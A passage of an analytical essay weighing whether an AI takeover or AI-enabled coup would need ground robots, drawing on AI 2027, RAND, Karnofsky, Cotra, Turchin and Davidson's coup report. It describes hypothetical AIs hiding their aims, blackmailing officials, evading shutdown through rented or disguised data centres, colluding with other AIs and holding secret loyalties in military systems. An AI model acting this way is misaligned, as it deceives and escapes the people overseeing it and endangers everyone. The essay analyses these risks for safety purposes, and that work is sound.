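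Searching, arresting and detaining people would change much less, because these tasks need hands and the strength to hold someone who struggles. Officials could quickly give the Hangzhou robot arrest powers, but a 98 kg machine on wheels still could not climb stairs after a suspect or handcuff him. Robots would need better bodies as well as better software to do this, since humanoids still lack reliable hands. Until then, an occupier that wants prisoners alive and houses intact needs people for this work, though they could be local police taking instructions from an AI.

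## Whether an AI takeover would have to hold territory

To govern the village, an AI would need somebody to search houses and arrest people, and machines are still bad at both. But several writers on AI risk think an AI could take over the world without governing villages at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers occupy land because they want something from the people who live there, such as taxes, work or recruits.
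2. An AI might want nothing from those people, because machines could do the work.
3. If it did want something, it might get it without soldiers, by threatening people, by working through their own government, or because they chose to let AI make their decisions.
4. An AI could therefore gain lasting control over humanity without occupying anything.

### Would an AI need people?

The first step leaves out a common reason for occupation, which is to stop a defeated enemy from becoming dangerous again. The United States occupied Japan in 1945 largely for this reason. An AI might also want to control people it had no use for, since they could attack its data centres or build a rival AI.

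Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the second step in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they point out that a person and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same in almost every kind of work once AI is far more intelligent than people. But both examples are of mental work, so they are little help in judging when machines could replace electricians.

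The writer Gregory Stock argues nearly the opposite in Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* He says a superintelligent AI would have no need to get rid of people, because they are very useful and already serve it willingly. If he is right, an AI would again have no need to occupy territory, because it could get what it wants without force.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that trade would not guarantee people a role. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. But he says this principle does not protect horses from the glue factory once people have cars.

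A rough calculation shows why it might not protect people either. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size, producing an average of 10 W per square metre, would generate about 20 kW, enough to run more than 60 humanoid robots at the 0.3 kW each that Todd estimates for Tesla's Optimus. An AI with robots as capable as people would get far more work out of the land by covering it with solar panels than by using it to grow food for a human worker.

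If a plague killed everyone one day, as Ajeya Cotra imagines in Asterisk, today's AI systems would not last long, because no AI yet has robots that can maintain its power supply and servers. A reader commenting on the newsletter Understanding AI quoted its observation that few if any robots can fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers, and suggested banning robots that could, so that computers would go on needing people.

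### Killing everyone

An AI that killed everyone would have nobody left to govern. Yudkowsky and Soares consider everyone's death by far the most likely result of building AI smarter than people, according to *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page on the book's website. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." The book compares people to orangutans, which lose their forests because humans want the land.

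According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), an AI seeking physical power might begin by paying or blackmailing people to act for it. It could then gain leverage by hacking the systems that control infrastructure, and only later take control of complex machinery and robots. The robots would not have to patrol streets for the AI to gain power this way.

According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book also includes a fictional story in which people turn to an AI for help with a disaster it secretly caused. The reviewer accepts that an AI could defeat people if it surpassed them as far as an adult surpasses a small child. She finds the book much less convincing on whether a laboratory might build such an AI overnight, without warning.

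Michael Vermeer led a RAND study of whether an AI could kill everyone, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for AI to wipe out. The researchers considered three kinds of catastrophe and asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out.

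Survivors are the main difficulty. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, there would be one person for every 170 km². An AI trying to find them all would need machines that could search remote places, including underground shelters.

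But RAND considered human extinction, which a takeover doesn't require. An AI could keep lasting control of the planet while some people survived, as long as they couldn't threaten it. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI already in control wouldn't need to hurry, and could use some people against the rest. This is a fair reply about extinction, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control in some other way.

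Vermeer's team also concluded that the AI would have to be able to carry on without people. This condition is harder to avoid, because it applies to any AI that aims to keep running after the killing. Suppose a data centre depends on its power supply, its cooling and its network link, and each needs two repairs a year on average (an invented rate). The chance that the data centre runs for a year without a repair is e^(−6), or about one in 400. Spare equipment would help, but eventually something would have to install more.

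So this route depends on ground robots, though mostly on ones with hands good enough to repair power lines and run factories. If Brooks is right that robot dexterity is more than ten years away, an AI that planned carefully would have to keep people alive for at least that long. Slow progress in robotics would give less protection against an AI that misjudged how well its machines would work without people, or one that did not care whether it survived.

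### Ruling by threat

An AI could instead leave people alive and threaten to harm them if they disobeyed. How well the threat worked would depend on what the AI demanded. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky suggests that AIs could set up a headquarters with enough destructive power that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. This kind of deterrence only requires people to leave the AI alone, which is usually easier than making them build factories or hand over weapons.

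In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape found that bombing civilians rarely made a government give in. Air power worked better when it convinced leaders that their armed forces could no longer achieve their aims, often with help from ground forces. Thousands of drone strikes a week on Kherson have likewise not made its officials obey Russia. Britain had more success in Iraq in the 1920s when it made limited demands, such as calling sheikhs to a meeting.

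An AI might be able to threaten worse harm than the air forces Pape studied. He treated nuclear weapons as a special case because they can do more damage than a society could bear. But a threat, like a curfew, works only if people believe that obeying will make them safer. Suppose a government thinks the AI has a 90% chance of destroying its country if the government resists and an 80% chance if it obeys. Obeying then reduces the risk by only 10 percentage points. An AI would therefore find it hard to coerce people who suspected it of planning to kill everyone.

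Karnofsky also imagines AIs threatening individuals, such as political leaders or the chief executives of companies that run many AIs. Pape's evidence does not cover private blackmail, which might well work on some people. But any victim could go to the police. If each has a 10% chance of doing so (again an invented figure), an AI that blackmails five people has a 59% chance of keeping the secret. With 20 victims, the chance falls to 12%.

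A threat also reveals that the AI is hostile, so the AI needs protection from shutdown before it openly threatens anyone. Karnofsky thinks AIs might be able to defend some territory with drones and other military equipment that people had already given them to operate, or make a deal with a government for its help. The AI would then have to hold its headquarters but not police a population. If ground robots still worked poorly, it would have to rely on aerial drones and human guards, who might change sides.

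### Governing through people

An AI may not need to threaten people if their leaders already trust it. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI gains control mostly by giving good advice.

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI system Agent-4 does most of its research. Agent-4's aims differ from the company's, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks evidence of this to the press. With a Chinese rival only two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

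Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain. Senior officials and military leaders soon talk to Agent-5 for hours almost every day. By December Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. So it works within the political system, trades favours, and considers blackmail only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught.

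| Date in the scenario | What the AI has gained | Who does the physical work | Could people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Much of the company's daily work | People | Yes |
| December 2027 | The trust of senior officials | People | Probably for the last time |
| End of 2028 | A place in the armed forces and control of new factories | People, plus a million new robots a month | Not in practice |
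| 2029 | Factory zones around the world | Mostly robots | No |
| Mid-2030 | Enough machines to do without people | Robots | No, and it kills almost everyone |

In AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 gains control about a year before robots arrive in large numbers. It has no army in December 2027, the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The United States then willingly builds the robots to keep up with China. The scenario's output of a million robots a month is about 240 times current humanoid production as counted by IDC, though the scenario's robots are of many kinds. Agent-5 uses drones against the few survivors at the end, but it never has to occupy a hostile country.

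Kokotajlo makes the same point more generally, arguing that people may lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover well before any AI visibly rules them. When they lose it, soldiers could still be guarding the bridge in the village just as before.

The AI 2027 scenario is a detailed story, not evidence that events would go this way. AI 2027 notes that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems plausible while officials want to keep using the AI anyway. It is less plausible that an AI with only a lobbyist's skill could hide its real aims from so many officials for more than two years.

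Money could help an AI in the same way that trust could. AI Frontiers reports that an AI with an account on the social network X came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after it asked its followers for money to hire a server. But people set up the account and chose to donate. Money would be less useful to an AI that people were trying to stop, because governments can freeze bank accounts and arrest the people it pays.

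People might also discover what the AI was doing and shut it down. In AI 2027, one changed vote on the committee would have produced a tie. In the scenario's second ending, which starts from the same meeting, people slow down and stay in control.

A shutdown might have to be almost complete to work. If people shut down 99.9% of the roughly 300 million AI copies in Karnofsky's estimate, about 300,000 would remain. Agent-4 has that many copies in AI 2027, although those copies think at least 50 times as fast as a person.

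Karnofsky assumes that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The remaining copies would therefore need about 30,000 leading AI chips of 2023, which would use around 40 MW. That is too much for a basement but would fit in one ordinary data centre. The AI could rent the data centre through a human ally, or use a company's servers and disguise its activity as the company's work. The investigators would have to find out which of many similar buildings the AI was in.

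AIs could be easier to shut down if they did not all cooperate. A reader asked Karnofsky why AIs with different goals would side with one another, and suggested that rivalry between them might give people time to react. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that AIs trained in similar ways might find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal at humanity's expense.

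An AI that governs through people also depends on their continued obedience. When Denmark's government stopped cooperating, Germany had soldiers there to take over. An AI with no forces of its own would have to find other people to do the same. Slow progress in ground robots would not prevent this kind of takeover, but it would give people longer to reverse it.

### Handing over decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI planning to take it. Companies and governments let AI do more and more of their work because it is cheaper or better than people. Those that refuse fall behind their competitors. People end up with little influence over the economy or the state, even if each AI is doing what its owner asked.

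Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people's interests for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat them. If AI did most of the work, that limit would weaken. Some states funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and are less responsive to them.

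This could happen while people were getting richer, so many might see no reason to protest. About 60% of American GDP now goes to labour. Suppose, for illustration, that total wages grow by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 20%. After 20 years, total wages would be almost 50% higher but would make up only about 2% of the economy.

Ground robots matter to this argument mainly because they could replace police and soldiers. A government cannot badly mistreat the people it recruits soldiers from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both checks through better surveillance and autonomous military units, and think it could make protest and revolution much less effective.

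Decisions could pass to AI long before ground control is automated. If a minister signs whatever an AI drafts, human officials will enforce it, so no robots are needed. But as long as the police are human, the public could still revolt, and the police might join them. People who work with their hands, such as electricians and nurses, could also still strike. Slow ground automation would therefore do little to prevent the handover, but it would preserve some ways to reverse it.

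Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would give up control so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual decline for including feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. Real societies also contain people who organise against changes they fear. He argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before such AI exists, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure through a bank run.

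Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to lobby against restrictions, and that a government that supported the unemployed out of AI profits would gain power over them. This explains how resistance could fail, but they say much less about open conflict, so part of Jedlička's criticism stands.

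He expects conflict to change the course of events, but he does not show that the opponents of AI would win. Some outcomes could be worse for people. For example, a government that no longer trusted its police during mass protests might hurry to replace them with machines. Resistance would have a better chance before that replacement, and slow progress in ground robots would allow more time for it.

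### Where slow ground robots would still matter

The slow automation of ground operations hardly affects whether an AI could gain control by advising governments or by making decisions that people handed to it, because human officials and soldiers would do the physical work in both cases. It matters more if the AI makes open threats, because it then has to protect its computers. It matters most if the AI kills everyone, because it would then need robots to replace the people who keep it running.

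An AI that governed through people would be more likely to keep control if robots that could replace human workers and soldiers arrived soon. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that people discover the AI is governing through them and shut it down. If the robots arrive after two years, the AI has a 64% chance of lasting until then. If they take ten years, its chance falls to 11%.

The 20% is invented, and it would probably change over time. People might get better at detecting such an AI, but they might also come to depend on it so heavily that they would not switch it off even if they detected it.

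## How small a ground force could be enough

An AI or a dictator might not have to police every village but might still need some force on the ground, perhaps to seize a few buildings in a capital or guard the computers the AI runs on. Occupying the whole world at the troop density Britain had in Malaya would take 160 million soldiers and police. A few hundred people, and sometimes fewer, have taken over whole countries in coups.

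### Coups by small forces

Coup plotters today have to persuade soldiers to join them, or at least to stand aside. In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report for the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that autonomous weapons would let plotters use obedient machines instead. They add that even partial automation would be dangerous, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. They cite 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

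Gabon is a poor example because France reversed the coup within two days. About 150 soldiers, gendarmes and police arrested President M'ba at night in February 1964 (not 1963, the date Davidson and colleagues give) without firing a shot. France, which had a defence treaty with Gabon, sent paratroopers who put him back in office. The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, lists the coup with failed attempts. Ruth First, who wrote a study of African coups, cites Gabon as a country where outsiders reinstated a government that had already fallen.

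Other coups support the argument better. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, an article about Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, gives figures for the 1966 coup in Ghana and the 1961 coup in South Korea, in which General Park Chung Hee took power.

| Coup | Plotters' force | Size of the army | Plotters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon, 1964 (reversed) | 150, including police | about 600 | up to 25% |
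| Dahomey, 1967 | 60 | about 800 a few years earlier | about 8% |
| Ghana, 1966 | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| South Korea, 1961 | 3,500 | 600,000 | 0.6% |

South Korea had about 26 million people, so Park's 3,500 soldiers could not have occupied it. But the army he took over had about 23 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, slightly more than the rule of thumb for an occupation. He didn't need to raise a large force because the country already had one that accepted his orders.

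### Why other forces stay out

The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains such results in his book *Seizing Power* by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what everyone else is doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had lived through several coups. Most told him that they had joined the side they expected to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*).

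Suppose an officer thinks the coup has a chance p of succeeding. Let G be what he gains from having joined if it succeeds, and L what he loses from having joined if it fails, both compared with staying in barracks. Joining is the better choice when

p × G > (1 − p) × L.

If failure would hurt someone four times as much as success would benefit him, he joins a coup only if he thinks its chance of success is above 80%. This is why plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. A convincing broadcast can raise his estimate of that chance without any increase in their forces.

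A coup can succeed without most officers joining it. Davidson and colleagues list reasons units have stayed out of past coups, including fear of bloodshed, threats against key commanders, inertia, and confusion that lasts until it is too late to act. Each unit that waits makes the plotters look stronger to other units.

Robots could make waiting more common. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says a plotter could succeed with 10% of an army's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Instructing armed robots to stay neutral would help whoever secretly controlled the other tenth, even though it sounds like a sensible safety rule. Human soldiers could still intervene, so the danger depends on how many the army has kept.

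Governments have traditionally guarded against coups by keeping several armed forces that watch one another. The political scientist Erica De Bruin, whose book is the source for the three small coups above, found that this makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. According to Hamilton College, where she taught, it works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that an armed rival also makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate. For machines, Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend using several independent AI suppliers and letting no single person command enough of the systems to stage a coup.

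### Large and stable states

Gabon, Dahomey and Ghana were small states that had become independent within the previous 25 years. Orbach criticises Singh's book on similar grounds, because seven of the eight coups it examines in detail took place in Ghana. Failed coups in larger countries suggest that obedient robots would help in some cases and not in others.

In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters cancelled their attack on the parliament because they expected their troops to disobey, a worry they would not have had with robots.

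In Tokyo in February 1936, the rebels already had over a thousand soldiers and occupied much of the city centre. They failed because the emperor ordered the rest of the army to put them down. Additional obedient troops would not have given the rebels the emperor's authority.

In 2016, Turkish rebels seized a major television station and announced that they had won, much as Singh would advise. But President Erdoğan escaped and spoke to the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Robots might have driven the crowds away, but if they had massacred people to do it, footage from thousands of phones could have brought loyal units out of their barracks to fight the rebels.

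Successful military coups are very rare in mature democracies, so there is little direct evidence about them. On AXRP, Davidson attributes their rarity to soldiers being loyal to the constitution and expecting their colleagues to be too. He thinks a head of state could overcome this obstacle more easily than an AI company could. A president could argue openly that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. A company would have to hide the robots' loyalty to it from every later test, and make that loyalty work across hundreds of different AI systems controlling different equipment. Davidson says this may turn out to be impossible.

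*AI-enabled coups* describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. In the first three, robots might be openly loyal to one person, secretly loyal to an outsider, or hacked. These three require an army that has already deployed autonomous weapons widely, so slow progress in ground robots would delay them. The fourth is to build a private force in secret. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, this might take only 10,000 obedient military drones.

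Aerial drones could keep soldiers in their barracks and crowds off the streets, but they couldn't arrest a minister inside a building. Plotters could leave such arrests to a few dozen loyal people, so the machines wouldn't have to be good at the jobs that are hardest for ground robots.

Using fewer people also makes a plot easier to hide. If each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), a plot known to 150 people has about a 5% chance of staying secret, compared with 82% for a plot known to ten. The real difference may be smaller, because plotters often deceive their own troops. In Gabon, one officer told his company that it was going on ordinary night manoeuvres.

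Some AI-enabled coups would need no robots, so slow ground automation gives almost no protection against them. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, officers hack the AI system that advises the whole army so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad military support. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio broadcast, but more persuasively. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which is very good at hacking, already reduces the number of people needed for targeted disruption.

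### The week after a coup

Coup plotters also have to keep the power they seize. According to Time, Luttwak advised them to demobilise their own troops quickly, before the commanders attempted a second coup, and to raise the army's pay. Robots without ambitions would not need to be demobilised, but if the plotters' AI had hidden aims, they would have armed a rival much more dangerous than the commanders.

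The rest of the country also has to cooperate. On AXRP, Davidson describes military rulers in Ghana who handed power back to a more democratic government after discontent spread through society. They could force people to obey individual orders, but the country could not function well if enough people refused to cooperate. He expects powerful AI to weaken this check, because a new ruler could use it to replace people who refused to work.

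Software alone could replace officials who write letters and process taxes, but replacing striking electricians or dockers would require robots with good hands. The ruler could instead send police to force the strikers back to work. This would depend on the existing police continuing to report for duty, because 10,000 drones in a country of 50 million would be only 0.2 per 1,000 inhabitants, less than a tenth of the US Constabulary's density in occupied Germany.

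### Guarding the places an AI depends on

An AI that people openly opposed would have to protect its data centres and the power plants and factories that keep them running. Nobody knows how many sites that would involve. If, for illustration, there were 500 sites and the AI posted 200 armed machines at each, it would need 100,000 machines, or one for every 1,600 soldiers and police in the worldwide occupation.

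If each site is a square kilometre and half its machines are charging or under repair, the other 100 can be spaced 40 m apart along the fence. Such a site suits ground robots much better than a battlefield does. The ground is paved and mapped, so mud and hills would hardly delay the automation of this kind of guarding. Chargers and spare parts are close by, and the robots can use short-range links or cables that are hard to jam. Robot dogs already patrol some American air bases.

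The total grows if the AI also has to protect what lies outside the fence. The table adds 100 km of power lines per site, with a machine every 500 m, and then a town of 100,000 people, policed at 20 per 1,000 residents. All these figures are invented except the 20 per 1,000, which is a common rule of thumb.

| What the AI controls | Machines needed | Share of a worldwide occupation |
|---|---|---|
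| 500 sites | 100,000 | 0.06% |
| The sites and their power lines | 200,000 | 0.13% |
| The sites, power lines and nearby towns | 1.2 million | 0.75% |

Policing the towns accounts for a million of the 1.2 million machines, and it is the work robots do worst. An AI could avoid most of it by choosing remote sites or relying on local police who still obeyed their government.

Even the smallest force would need support. With one technician for every ten machines, 100,000 machines would need 10,000 technicians. Ukraine contracted more than 22,000 ground robots in about half a year, so ordering 100,000 at that rate would take a little over two years. A government could do that openly, but an AI without a government's help would struggle to hide it.

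Ground guards also can't stop a missile. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin points out that an AI running in a few data centres would be vulnerable to air strikes, sabotage, shutdown codes and power cuts. Spreading out would help against air strikes. If an attack had a 90% chance of destroying each site independently, an AI with five sites would have a 59% chance of losing them all, while one with 500 would keep about 50 on average. But the surviving sites would eventually run out of spare chips if the attack also destroyed the chip factories.

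People's reluctance to attack might protect the AI better than a ground force would. If hospitals and banks ran on the same computers as the AI, a government would hesitate to bomb those computers, and human guards would probably go on protecting them from saboteurs. The AI would need its own ground force only after it lost that protection.

### How many workers an AI would still need

Armed machines that guard a data center do not repair its servers. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) says that to manage without any human workers, AI would have to maintain its power supply, mine quartz, turn the quartz into chips and build new power plants. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

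Timothy B. Lee disagreed with her in the Asterisk debate. He gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee mainly argues that machines spread slowly through the physical world even after they work. Six years before the debate, he reported on small delivery robots that drove along pavements at a university and seemed about to spread everywhere. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, but they still weren't everywhere by the time of the debate, perhaps because repairs and human help left little profit. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with human abilities to at least 100 million reliable, affordable robots.

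Cotra expects stronger incentives in the chip industry, where demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, and she expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Lee doubts that this would be enough, because much of what chip workers know is not written down. He thinks that if they all vanished but left their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work because it is profitable, or that the AI could learn by trial and error. Her first reply is more convincing for a leading chip factory than for an obscure valve supplier, where automation would save little money.

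How many people an AI still needs may matter more for a takeover than when it stops needing any. Cotra accepts that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay firmly in control while people still did key physical tasks. In the debate, she guessed that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She asked whether a future AI with millions of robots might need only thousands of people, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them.

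Lee agreed that AI could direct workers in this way a decade or more before robots replaced them, but thought it would take far more than thousands of them because the remaining work would be scattered. Even if a robot did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would still have to be there to do the rest. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or thread cables through crawl spaces.

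Both numbers could come from similar assumptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI depends on a million sites, each of which needs five minutes of human help a day. That is about 15,000 full-time jobs. But if every site needs someone present around the clock, the AI needs 4.2 million people working 40 hours a week. Better planning and machines that can wait longer for help would bring the number down towards Cotra's, while urgent breakdowns would push it up towards Lee's.

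An AI could pay, persuade or coerce a few thousand people much more easily than tens of millions. Cotra warned that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of defectors could be enough to support a takeover. If it needed 30 million workers, they and their families might come to 75 million people. Controlling them by force would take 1.5 million soldiers and police, at 20 per 1,000 people, which is more than the AI needed for the 500 sites, their power lines and the nearby towns combined. Slow ground automation would make coercion much harder, but it would matter less if the workers didn't know who they were working for, or didn't mind.

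Some of the evidence since then favours Cotra. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 was more than five times the count a year earlier. But Lee also wanted to see low costs and easy repairs, and makers rarely publish how often their humanoids break down.

### Robots before extinction

An AI that meant to kill everyone and carry on afterwards couldn't rely on even a thousand human workers, so it would need robots. Turchin separates this aim from two others that don't require robots. An AI could kill everyone and itself, or it could enslave people and rule through their labour.

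Turchin describes how an AI might kill everyone and survive, even if extremely intelligent AI and microscopic robots are impossible. The AI first gains power in one country with human help, perhaps as the secret adviser to an elected politician. It then has robots build more robots there, partly underground, and waits until this new economy is about as large as the world's before attacking everyone else.

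Turchin doubts that an AI could take every country at once, because a method that works on a dictator may not work in a democracy, and the timing would be hard to coordinate. Taking one country first would make a takeover slower, and riskier because other AIs might take over other countries during the delay and become rivals.

He suggests that the building stage might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. That looks very fast, because growing from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, so the number would have to double every five weeks. At one doubling a year, the pace Cotra used as an example in the debate, the same growth would take ten years, and people would have most of that time to notice the factories.
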